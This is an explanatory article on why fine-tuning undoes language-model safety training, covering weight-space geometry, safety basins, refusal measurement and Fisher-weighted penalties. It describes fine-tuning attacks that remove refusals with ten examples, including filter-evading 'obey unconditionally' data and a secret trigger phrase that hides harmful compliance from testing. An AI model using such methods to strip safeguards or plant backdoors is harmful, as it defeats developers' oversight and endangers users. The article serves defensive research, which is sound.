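# The weight-space geometry of safety in fine-tuned language models

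## How fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training

Fine-tuning trains an existing neural network further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Developers use it to turn a general language model into, for example, a tutor or a coding assistant. The model they start from has usually been through two stages of training. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions or refuse harmful ones. Instruction and safety training then produce an aligned model, which answers ordinary requests and refuses dangerous ones. Fine-tuning an aligned model often weakens its refusals, even when the new data contain nothing harmful.

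### Weights as a point in space

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies the inputs to each layer. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights. These weights, listed in a fixed order, are the coordinates of a point in a space of 175 billion dimensions, and a model with different weights corresponds to a different point in that space.

At each training step, an algorithm computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the desired text a low probability, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. These steps trace a path through weight space, and fine-tuning extends that path from the aligned weights, θ, to θ + Δθ. The difference Δθ is the displacement, and ΔW is the same quantity for a single weight matrix W. When the fine-tuning data are mathematics problems, the loss contains no term for refusals,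 so nothing in the procedure keeps the weights that refusals depend on from changing.

### The experiments of 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that a small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. They tested Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights anyone could download, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only by uploading data to the company. Their test set contained 330 harmful instructions, thirty for each of eleven categories drawn from the two companies' lists of prohibited uses. Before fine-tuning, both models refused almost all of them.

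The team then fine-tuned the models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers (harmful fine-tuning) and, separately, on ordinary public datasets (benign fine-tuning). Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct also includes images. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The figures below give the share of responses that scored 5.

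| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The ten-example run cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service and took five gradient steps on Llama-2. Training on harmful examples also left the models largely competent. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MT-Bench, a general test scored from 1 to 10, fell only from 8.00 to 7.46 after training on 100 such examples. Filtering the training data for harmful content would not have been enough to prevent the attack, because ten examples with no harmful content, written to make the model obey unconditionally, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 87.3%.

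Fine-tuning on benign data did less damage, but it weakened safety in every case tested. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Longer training did not. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 31.8% after one pass through Alpaca and 23.0% after five, probably because overfitting had made the model worse at answering requests, including harmful ones. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes of the damage, forgetting of the earlier safety training and an inherent tension between being helpful and being harmless, but did not decide between them.

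They also tried to fix this by mixing refusal examples into the new data. Adding 100 of these to the 100 harmful examples cut the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 91.8% to 23.0%. With Alpaca, where fine-tuning had raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, adding 250 refusal examples lowered it to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 lowered it to 22.1%.

Studies from 2026 still find that fine-tuning on benign data can undo safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models that had refused nearly all harmful prompts complied with up to 85.7% of them after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that take audio input.

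### How researchers measure refusal

Researchers usually measure a model's safety by its attack success rate (ASR), the fraction of its answers to a set of harmful prompts that a judge marks as unsafe. A lower ASR indicates a safer model. Despite the name, measuring ASR doesn't require an attack. In most of this literature, the prompts are plain requests and only the model's weights have changed. The ASR depends on both the prompts and the judge, and either can make it misleading.

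AdvBench, a popular prompt set, has 520 entries generated by a language model. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) counted 24 that ask for bomb-making instructions. A model could therefore score well or badly on AdvBench because of how it handles a narrow range of requests, and results on any prompt set are weak evidence about kinds of harm the set leaves out.

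The simplest judge is keyword detection, which counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" and as a successful attack otherwise. Qi and colleagues found that it errs in both directions. Some answers gave full harmful instructions and closed with a warning that the act was illegal, and the detector counted them as refusals because "illegal" was on its keyword list. When asked for an article linking vaccines to autism, a model wrote one explaining that the evidence shows no link, and the detector flagged it as harmful. For GPT-3.5 Turbo after one epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca, keyword detection counted 44.6% of answers as successful attacks, while the GPT-4 judge counted 31.8%.

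A judge model reads the request and the answer and applies a rubric. In the five-point rubric that Qi and colleagues used, a 2 is a cautious or general reply, a 3 engages with the request without proper care, and a 4 contains prohibited content but does not fulfill the request. To check the judge, GPT-4, four members of the team scored 400 answers themselves. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with GPT-4 was 0.54 for the five-point scores and 0.79 for a simple split into harmful and harmless. The judge is therefore much more reliable at deciding whether an answer was harmful than at rating how harmful it was.

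An answer may also comply in form but be useless. Souly and colleagues compared automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses, most of them to jailbreaks, which are prompts reworded to get past a model's refusals. On a scale from 0 to 1, judging responses by whether they contained refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on average. Part of that error arises because jailbreaks tend to make answers worse, so it is probably smaller, though unlikely to be zero, for fine-tuned models given plain requests.

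Changing the judge can also change the result. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six automated judges over the same human-labelled answers. On the harder of two datasets, roughly a third of the attacks that one widely used judge counted as successful had failed according to the human labels. Two equally safe models may therefore have an ASR of 10% in one paper and 15% in another, so comparisons within a single paper are more reliable.

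### Directions, subspaces and low-rank changes

Methods that try to protect refusals mostly work by treating some directions of movement differently from others. A 2×2 matrix is enough to show the tools. Suppose fine-tuning has changed a small weight matrix by

ΔW = the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2).

ΔW has four entries, so it is a displacement in a four-dimensional space. The obvious directions in that space each change a single weight, such as the top-left one. But a direction can also change several weights at once, and the same displacement can be written in terms of such directions. For example, if M₁ has rows (½, ½) and (½, ½), and M₂ has rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½), then ΔW = 3M₁ + M₂.

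Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into pieces. Each piece responds to one direction of input, produces one direction of output, and has a strength, called its singular value. The matrix here has singular values 3 and 1. An input along (1, 1) activates only the first piece and comes out three times as long, while an input along (1, −1) activates only the second and keeps its length. The rank of a matrix is the number of pieces with a strength above zero, which is 2 here.

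A subspace is the set of all combinations of some chosen directions. The multiples of M₁, for example, form a one-dimensional subspace. Projecting a displacement onto this subspace keeps the part that lies in it and drops the rest, so ΔW becomes 3M₁, whose entries are all 1.5. One can also remove the part along M₁ and keep the part along M₂, which would be useful if M₁ were a direction in which refusals are easily damaged. In a real model, such directions are hard to identify.

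Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the rank of the displacement from the outset. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze the original matrix W and trained two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change ΔW = BA. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, with r much smaller than d or k, so ΔW has rank at most r. In the small example, LoRA with r = 1 could produce 3M₁ (a column of two 1.5s times a row of two 1s) but never the full ΔW. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, and LoRA with r = 2 trains about 49,000 numbers instead. B starts at zero, so the path still begins at the original weights. LoRA was designed to save memory. It limits the displacement's rank but not its length, and it does not steer the displacement away from anything that matters for safety.

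The length of a weight change alone is a poor guide to its effect on safety, because the safety loss rises faster in some directions than in others. Directions in which it rises quickly are called sharp, or high-curvature, and those in which it rises slowly are called flat. If a step of 0.1 raises the safety loss by 0.5 in a sharp direction and by 0.005 in a flat one, the curvatures differ by a factor of a hundred, and two weight changes of equal length can leave one model safe and another unsafe. Several methods estimate these differences with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the model's output distribution changes with a small step in each direction.

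### Fine-tuning as a constrained problem

With these terms the aim can be put exactly. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, write it as a search over displacements:

minimise task loss(θ + Δθ), subject to safety loss(θ + Δθ) ≤ safety loss(θ) + ε.

The task loss measures how badly the model does on the new data. The safety loss is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the right responses, mostly refusals, in a separate safety dataset. The tolerance ε is the largest rise in safety loss that the developer will accept. The safe region is the set of displacements that satisfy the inequality.

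Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that a good average safety loss can hide bad failures on individual prompts. Suppose the average loss over 100 safety prompts may rise by at most ε = 0.1. If the loss rises by 1.9 on five prompts and doesn't change on the rest, the average rises by 0.095 and the model passes, even though the probability of the proper refusal on those five prompts has dropped to about a seventh of its original value. A given ε also doesn't correspond to a fixed attack success rate (ASR), because the loss is computed on prewritten refusals, while ASR is measured on the model's own responses.

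Whether the approach can work depends on three separate questions. The first is whether there is a safe region large enough to be useful. Some region must exist, because the loss changes continuously with the weights and a small enough step will satisfy any ε above zero, but its size has to be measured by experiment. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provided the first evidence of a sizeable region by moving the weights of aligned models in random directions and retesting them. Yet five gradient steps on harmful examples broke Llama-2's refusals, so the edge of the region must be close to the aligned weights in some directions.

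The safe region is also hard to describe. Nobody can map a boundary in billions of dimensions, and checking the safety loss throughout training takes suitable data and extra computation. The crudest substitute is a ball, which keeps the length of the weight change Δθ below some radius and requires no safety data. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves that inside such a ball the safety loss can rise by at most the radius times a constant that bounds how steeply the loss changes nearby. The proof assumes that this constant exists, but it would also have to be small for the guarantee to be of much practical use. A ball also treats sharp and flat directions alike.

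The remaining question is whether useful fine-tuned models lie inside the region, since a constraint that preserves every refusal doesn't help if it also prevents the model from learning its task. Chen and colleagues compared a penalty on distance with a penalty on the alignment loss itself, using Llama-2-7B. The distance penalty could keep the alignment loss low, but it left the model worse at the new task. Their alignment data were general instructions with no special focus on refusals, so the result is only indirect evidence about safety. It still suggests that a ball describes the region poorly, because it excludes some models that are both useful and well aligned.

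### Who applies the constraint

A training constraint, such as a penalty or projection, works only if the person fine-tuning the model uses it. Someone who downloads a model's weights to make it answer harmful requests will leave the constraint out. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall weights once they are public, and that fine-tuning can bypass the safeguards trained into them. Qi and colleagues suggested licences that require a particular training method or a safety check before release, but conceded that these terms would be difficult to enforce against an adversary.

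A company that offers fine-tuning as a service holds the weights and runs the training, so it can impose a constraint on every customer, including a hostile one, who controls only the data. A method's resistance to harmful examples matters most in this setting. Testing the finished model is limited protection, because it can miss harmful behavior that a secret phrase triggers. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that complied fully with 4.2% of their harmful instructions, and with 63.3% once they appended such a phrase to each.

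A developer who wants to keep a model's refusals can also lose them by accident. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes an aligned model as a tutor for schoolchildren, trusts the original safety training and takes no further precautions. Such a company would have good reason to accept a safety constraint on fine-tuning, as long as the model still learned to tutor.

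## The safety basin found by perturbing weights at random

In 2024, Peng and colleagues moved the weights of aligned models in random directions. The models' refusals hardly changed up to a certain distance, then disappeared almost at once. The team named the flat region around the aligned weights the safety basin.

### How the measurement works

The experiment starts with a random direction d in weight space, which is one random number, drawn from a bell curve, for every weight in the model. Layers differ in size, so the team rescaled the direction layer by layer:

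d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖

Here θᵢ is the weights of layer i, and ‖θᵢ‖ is their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. After rescaling, the random part for each layer has the same norm as the layer. The perturbed model has weights θ + αd̂, so α = 0.1 moves every layer by a tenth of its norm.

The team moved along this line in 20 steps. At each step, they gave the perturbed model the first 80 harmful prompts from AdvBench and computed the ASR by keyword detection. They used deterministic decoding, so any change in the model's answers came from the weights.

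The researchers tested Llama-2-7b-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. All four gave a curve with a flat floor around α = 0 and then a rise so steep that the researchers compared it to a step function. The basins differed in depth and width, and the basin of the 13-billion-weight Llama-2 was wider than that of the 7-billion-weight version. The same shape appeared when they moved along two random directions at once, when they replaced keyword detection with Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and when they replaced AdvBench with the harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues. The flat floor surprised them because fine-tuning breaks refusals so easily that they had thought the aligned weights might sit at a sharp point, where a small move in any direction would reduce safety.

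Part of the high ASR outside the basin comes from models that can no longer write coherently. At α = ±0.5, Llama-2 produced strings of unrelated words, which keyword detection counts as successful attacks. But its output was fluent for α between about −0.4 and 0.4, and in part of that range it complied with harmful requests. At α = −0.25, it solved a simple sum and then began a tutorial on distributing computer viruses. At α = +0.25, it refused to write the tutorial but could no longer do the sum. The basin therefore extended further in the positive direction, and a model inside it could have lost other abilities.

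The basin also depends on the prompts. With jailbreak prompts written for Llama-2, safety varied even near the aligned weights, and some perturbed versions of the model were safer than the original. That test used only six prompts, four of which jailbroke the unperturbed model.

### Whether only safety has a basin

Peng and colleagues repeated the experiment with three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Llama-2's scores changed gradually, and the best score did not always come at α = 0. In abstract algebra the score also peaked at α = 0.2, and in US foreign policy it was slightly higher at α = 0.15 than at α = 0. The researchers concluded that the basin shape was unique to safety.

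In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) traced the contrast to how the earlier researchers had scored the two abilities. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who compared distance penalties.) They point out that the MMLU test used the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers, which change smoothly with the weights, while the safety test classified each written answer as a refusal or not. When they scored written answers on every test, general knowledge, mathematics and coding had basins too, but the curve was smooth on the probability-based measure.

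The steep edge therefore comes partly from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model always picks its most likely reply, the probability of a refusal can fall from 99% to 51% without changing the ASR. The safety loss rises as that probability falls, so a flat ASR is weak evidence that the safety loss is flat.

Chen and colleagues argue that scoring isn't the whole explanation. They made nine copies of Qwen2.5-7B, added different random noise to the weights of each, and asked each one for help hacking a government database. The noise changed the wording of the replies, but all nine models refused.

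### VISAGE, a score for the basin

To compare models, Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of [S_max − S(α)] over α drawn uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5, counting only points where S(α) < S_max

S(α) is the ASR at distance α, and S_max is its largest possible value, 100. A higher score means the perturbed models refused more often. The team averaged the score over three random directions, after finding that three gave nearly the same result as eight.

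The final condition removes every point where all the attacks succeed, so VISAGE measures the basin's depth much better than its width. If one model refuses everything up to α = 0.1, another refuses everything up to α = 0.4, and both comply with everything beyond those points, both score 100. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest width as a measure for future work.

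The ranking also depends on the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's request. Llama-3 had no default system prompt, so the team gave it Llama-2's, which includes an instruction to avoid harmful content.

| Model | VISAGE with system prompt | VISAGE without | ASR before perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 90.40 | 81.10 | 0.38% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 85.32 | 80.68 | 0.19% |
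| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 82.04 | 64.90 | 1.15% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.37 | 73.56 | 2.5% |

Without system prompts, Llama-3's lead over Llama-2 almost disappears and Mistral drops below Vicuna. An earlier version of Mistral had its score fall from 74.11 to 20.78. The basin therefore depends on both the weights and the prompt.

Others have since used VISAGE to judge repairs to fine-tuned models. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares four versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, and the one repaired by the paper's own method scores highest, at 56.1.

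### The link to fine-tuning

Peng and colleagues then asked whether a higher VISAGE score means that a model's refusals survive fine-tuning better. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2 and Vicuna on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, and tested the fine-tuned models on all 520 AdvBench prompts. The last column gives the ASR after fine-tuning on a mix of 100 harmful and 100 safe examples.

| Model | Aligned | 10 harmful | 50 harmful | 100 harmful | 100 harmful + 100 safe |
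|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% | 0.2% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% | 1.3% |

Llama-2 had the higher VISAGE score and the lower ASR throughout, which the team took as evidence that VISAGE measures the risk of fine-tuning in advance. This evidence is thin, because with only two models a meaningless score would have ranked them correctly half the time. The gap in ASR was four percentage points after ten examples and about one after a hundred, by which point both models were thoroughly unsafe. The paper also gives two different scores for Vicuna, 73.26 and 77.37.

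To track training, Peng and colleagues saved Llama-2's weights after each of five passes through the 100 harmful examples. They plotted these points on a plane through three models: the aligned model, the one trained on harmful data and the one trained on the mixture. A random direction would have been useless for this because it is nearly perpendicular to the path that training takes. On the plane, the model trained on harmful data moves further from the aligned weights with each pass and ends outside the low-ASR region, while the one trained on the mixture stays inside. The researchers concluded that safety remains intact as long as fine-tuning stays within the basin.

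That conclusion is circular if the basin is simply the set of weights at which the model still refuses, because an unsafe model is then outside it by definition. The map has this problem. It includes the fine-tuned models, so it must show a high ASR at any unsafe one, which describes the loss of safety but doesn't explain it.

The claim that fine-tuned models stay safe inside the basin can be tested if the basin's size is measured before fine-tuning, for example as the distance at which random perturbations make the model stop refusing harmful requests. The claim then implies that any fine-tuned model closer than that to the original will be safe.

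Real fine-tuning moves the weights much less than these perturbations did. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured the changes from reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them. Training all the weights of a 14-billion-weight model changed its main layers by about 0.0011 of their size, and training a 32-billion-weight model with LoRA changed them by about 0.00015. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports changes of about 0.0014 for reinforcement learning in two models and substantially larger changes for supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers. The largest random perturbations, at α = 0.5, were more than 350 times the largest of these reinforcement-learning changes.

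The direction of the weight change must matter a great deal, because fine-tuning often damages refusals and would almost never do so if only distance mattered.

### Why random steps miss the sharp directions

A simple calculation shows how large the effect of direction can be. For a small step away from the aligned weights, the safety loss rises by roughly

½ × (the sum, over all directions, of curvature × squared distance moved in that direction).

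Suppose a model has 10⁹ weights and that its safety loss has the same high curvature λ in 100 directions and none in the others. A random step of length 1 spreads its squared length evenly across all directions, so those 100 receive about 100/10⁹ = 10⁻⁷ of it. The safety loss therefore rises by about ½λ × 10⁻⁷.

If a fine-tuning step of the same length has 1% of its squared length in the sharp directions, the loss rises by ½λ × 10⁻², which is 100,000 times as much as for the random step. Because this rise grows with the square of the step's length, a random step would have to be about 316 times as long to raise the loss equally. A model can therefore have a wide basin in random directions and still lose its refusals after a short fine-tune.

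Testing more random directions would not reveal the danger. A random direction is so unlikely to have 1% of its squared length in those 100 directions that no feasible number of draws would find one that does.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, prove a general version of this result. They take a step of small length η in a uniformly random direction among n, and use the Fisher information matrix F, computed on examples of safe behaviour, to measure curvature. The expected rise in safety loss is

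(η² / 2n) · Tr(F) + O(η³),

where Tr(F) is the sum of the curvatures in all directions and O(η³) stands for terms that become negligible for small steps. In the example Tr(F) is 100λ, so a step of length 1 gives ½λ × 10⁻⁷ again. The theorem also covers single steps. If the curvature is concentrated in d directions, the rise is very unlikely to exceed the order of (d/n) · η² · λ_max, where λ_max is the highest curvature.

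The proof of this second statement requires the curvature in the remaining directions to be negligible, which is a strict condition when there are so many of them. If each of the other directions in the example had a millionth of the sharp curvature, together they would add ½λ × 10⁻⁶ to the damage from a random step, ten times what the sharp directions contribute. The fine-tuning step would then do about 9,000 times as much damage as the random one, instead of 100,000 times.

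Springer and colleagues use the theorem to describe what fine-tuning would do if its updates were random, and argue that real fine-tuning differs in two ways. The task determines the direction of each update, so the share of the update in the sharp directions can be far above d/n. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss can also bend a path that starts out harmless towards those directions.

### Basins in larger models and along chosen directions

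Chen and colleagues tested both random and chosen directions. They added noise with the same standard deviation to every weight, without rescaling by layer, and scored the models on MMLU, AdvBench, and mathematics and coding problems. Their main models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B.

Along random directions, each ability had its own basin. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was as wide as the general-knowledge basin, and the coding basin was narrower. In Mistral, the safety basin was much narrower than the general-knowledge basin. Basins also grew with model size. The smallest of six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion weights, had no clear basin, while the 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's. Three models that take both images and text also had basins, and their safety basins were narrower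 than their basins for reading text in images.

The team then used the gradient to search for the most damaging direction, the one in which a weight change of a given length raised the loss most. In all three models, every ability collapsed along this direction at the smallest distance plotted, although random noise of the same length had done no harm. The basin's extent therefore depends on direction, which is also why *AsFT* (2025) uses the term "narrow safety basin".

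Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. Chen and colleagues took three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and moved from the aligned weights towards and past each of them:

- The developer's own long-context version, which they treat as trained on data similar to the original, lay in a direction much like a random one.
- Fine-tuning on Alpaca gave a narrower and steeper basin.
- Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful AdvBench examples gave a direction in which refusals collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact.

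They also compared two sets of programming examples, one of secure code and one of code with hidden security flaws. Earlier research found that training on the flawed code makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics. Qwen's safety basin was much narrower along the direction of the flawed code than along that of the secure code. Its MMLU basin was equally wide in both directions, so a developer who tested only general ability would miss the difference.

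Chen and colleagues conjecture that benign fine-tuning should do no more harm than random noise, because it is meant to improve the model. By "benign" they mean training on data close to the original training data, and the long-context model fits the conjecture. Their Alpaca result shows that the conjecture does not extend to every harmless dataset, and most developers would use harmless data that differ from the original training data.

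Their distance measurements make it possible to test the basin's size as a predictor. They report a safety basin of σ = 0.003 for Qwen2.5-7B, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each weight. Over 7 billion weights, this noise has a total length of 0.003 × √(7 × 10⁹), or about 251.

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Length of displacement | Share of the noise length |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench | 0.071 | 0.03% |
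| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 | 1.3% |
| From aligned model back to base model | 25.98 | 10% |
| Developer's long-context version | 152.06 | 61% |

All five models lie within the distance at which random noise leaves refusals largely intact. One was trained on harmful examples, and another is the base model, which has had no safety training. The model that moved furthest did so in the direction that looked safest. The claim that safety survives within the basin therefore fails as a prediction about fine-tuned models.

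### A guarantee for fine-tuned weights

Chen and colleagues also prove a bound that holds in every direction, including the worst. Let S be any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses, and let ε now stand for random noise with standard deviation σ on every weight. For any fine-tuned weights θ + Δθ,

E[S(θ + Δθ + ε)] ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(E[S(θ + ε)]) − ‖Δθ‖ / σ ).

E is the average over the noise. Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability on the bell curve, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse.

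The idea comes from randomized smoothing, a method for protecting image classifiers from tampered inputs. Adding random noise to the aligned weights gives one distribution of models, and adding it to the fine-tuned weights gives another. If the distance between the two sets of weights is much smaller than the noise scale σ, the distributions overlap almost completely, so their average scores must be nearly equal, even if the score varies erratically from one model to the next.

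The bound applies to the average over noisy copies of the fine-tuned model, not to the fine-tuned model itself, which could in principle be unsafe even if most of the noisy copies refuse. To rely on the guarantee, a developer would have to add noise to the weights before using the model. Chen and colleagues also give a theorem for a single noisy copy, but it depends on how steeply the original score can change, and they acknowledge that the gradient of a neural network has no general bound.

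For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 and an average safety score of at least 0.9 under that noise. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, the guaranteed score after fine-tuning is Φ(1.28 − ‖Δθ‖/0.003). This is 0.83 for a displacement of 0.001, 0.61 for 0.003, and 0.5 for 0.0038. They list a guaranteed radius of 0.01, but at that distance the formula gives a guaranteed score of only 0.02.

The AdvBench fine-tune moved the weights by 0.071, about 18 times the distance at which the guarantee falls to one half. The larger Alpaca fine-tune moved them by 3.14, about 800 times that distance. The guaranteed score is effectively zero for both. An appendix to the paper gives σ as 0.03 instead of 0.003. That value would increase the distance to 0.038, but both fine-tunes moved the weights farther than that.

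The guarantee is this small because it must hold even in the worst direction. The noise has a length of 251 only because it is spread over 7 billion directions, and along any single one it typically moves the weights by about 0.003. A fine-tune moves along one direction, so the bound depends on how its length compares with 0.003. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region, but argue that it rarely follows the worst direction and so can go much further without harm. That is plausible for many datasets, but the guarantee doesn't cover these fine-tunes, so a developer still needs to know their direction.

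### Enlarging the basin

A wider basin would extend the guarantee, and Chen and colleagues propose a way to train for one. At each step, their GO optimizer adds random noise to the weights, computes the gradient at the noisy point and applies the update to the original weights. This trains the model to perform well throughout a neighbourhood of its weights.

They tried it on a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights, trained from scratch on web text with noise of σ = 0.01. They then fine-tuned this model and an ordinarily trained one on Alpaca. The loss on the original web text rose from 2.94 to 3.49 in the ordinary model and from 2.97 to 3.37 in the model trained with noise, so the new method cut forgetting by about a quarter. The model trained with noise started with a slightly higher loss but learned the new task about as quickly. These small models had no safety training, so the experiment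 gives little evidence about refusals.

Resistance to random noise also predicted forgetting imperfectly. The team compared their method with sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a model to withstand the worst nearby change to its weights instead of the average one and takes twice as much computation. They fine-tuned models from both methods on C4, another collection of web text, and measured the loss on the original text at increasing distances from the starting weights. The noise-trained model had forgotten less at longer distances, but a model trained with sharpness-aware minimization had the lower loss at shorter ones, even with a distance setting that made it less resistant to random noise than the noise-trained model. Fine-tuning moves weights in particular directions rather than random ones, so it makes sense that training against bad directions would help.

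The basin has not so far been widened enough for the guarantee to cover these fine-tunes. The guaranteed distance grows in proportion to σ. To keep the guaranteed score at one half, Qwen2.5-7B would need a basin about 18 times as wide for the AdvBench fine-tune and about 800 times as wide for the larger Alpaca one, and it would still have to refuse 90% of harmful prompts under the stronger noise. Going from 7 to 32 billion weights less than doubled the width. Even at σ = 0.01, the noise level used to train the small model, the guaranteed distance would be only 0.013.

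Chen and colleagues expect the gap to close eventually, because larger models have wider basins and, in theory, their weights need to move less to learn a new task. They accept that the gap remains in today's models, and that developers who cannot make the basin wide enough also need other alignment techniques to keep a model safe.

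## Fisher-weighted penalties on moving the weights

How far fine-tuning moves the weights doesn't by itself predict whether it will damage refusals, so a penalty on distance is imprecise. A better penalty would be large for movement in the few directions that change the model's answers to harmful prompts and very small for movement in the rest. Most attempts to build one start from the Fisher information matrix.

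### How the Fisher matrix measures a change in outputs

Let p(y|x) be the probability that the aligned model gives response y to prompt x, and q(y|x) the same probability after fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two models differ on that prompt:

KL = average of [log p(y|x) − log q(y|x)] over responses y sampled from the aligned model.

It is zero when the models respond identically, and it grows as the fine-tuned model gives less probability to the responses that the aligned model would have given. For a small displacement Δθ,

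log q(y|x) ≈ log p(y|x) + gᵀΔθ + ½ΔθᵀHΔθ,

where g is the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to the weights and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Substituting this into the KL divergence leaves one term that depends on the average of g and another that depends on the average of H.

The average of g is zero. The probabilities of all possible responses must sum to 1, so a weight change that raises some of them lowers others by the same total. Differentiating that sum a second time shows that the average of H is minus the average of ggᵀ. Averaging over safety prompts as well gives

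KL ≈ ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F = average of ggᵀ over safety prompts and the aligned model's responses to them.

F is the Fisher information matrix. Its diagonal entry Fᵢᵢ measures how strongly the outputs respond to a change in weight i alone. The off-diagonal entry Fᵢⱼ shows whether the effects of changing weights i and j reinforce or cancel each other.

To see where the numbers come from, suppose a model has a single weight w and refuses a harmful prompt with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is 99% at w = 4.6. As w increases from there, the log probability of refusing rises at a rate of 0.01 and the log probability of complying falls at a rate of 0.99. The Fisher value is the average of the squares of these rates, weighted by the probability of each answer, which is 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99², or about 0.0099. Nearly all of it comes from the compliant answer, which the model gives only 1% of the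 time.

Springer and colleagues prove that the rise in safety loss equals the average KL divergence if the aligned model reproduces the ideal responses exactly. Real models don't, so their safety loss can have a slope at the aligned weights, and the Fisher formula omits that slope. The formula measures change from the aligned model, so a penalty based on it will preserve the model's refusals and also any harmful answers the model was already giving.

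### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, turned this idea into a training method called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). They were working on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns one task and then another abruptly loses the first. EWC adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

task loss(θ + Δθ) + (μ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢᵢ(Δθᵢ)².

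The sum in the penalty is the KL approximation with the off-diagonal entries of F set to zero. The strength μ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. To protect refusals, a developer treats safety training as the old task and computes F on safety prompts.

*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) also gives a statistical interpretation of EWC alongside the first. After training on the old task, a bell curve centred on each weight's learned value can describe which values are plausible given the old data. The curve is narrow where the Fisher value is high, because the old data constrain that weight tightly, and wide where it is low. These curves then serve as prior probabilities for the weights when the network learns the new task, and the penalty grows as the weights move to values that are less probable under them.

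Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) tested EWC in a replication that reuses the original paper's title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They trained networks on altered versions of a handwritten-digit dataset. EWC greatly reduced forgetting compared with ordinary training, but the networks learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

### A two-weight example

Suppose the Fisher values of two weights are 100 and 0.01, and the task loss is lowest when both weights have moved by 1. If the task loss is ½(a − 1)² + ½(b − 1)², where a and b are the two movements, EWC with μ = 1 minimises

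½(a − 1)² + ½(b − 1)² + ½(100a² + 0.01b²).

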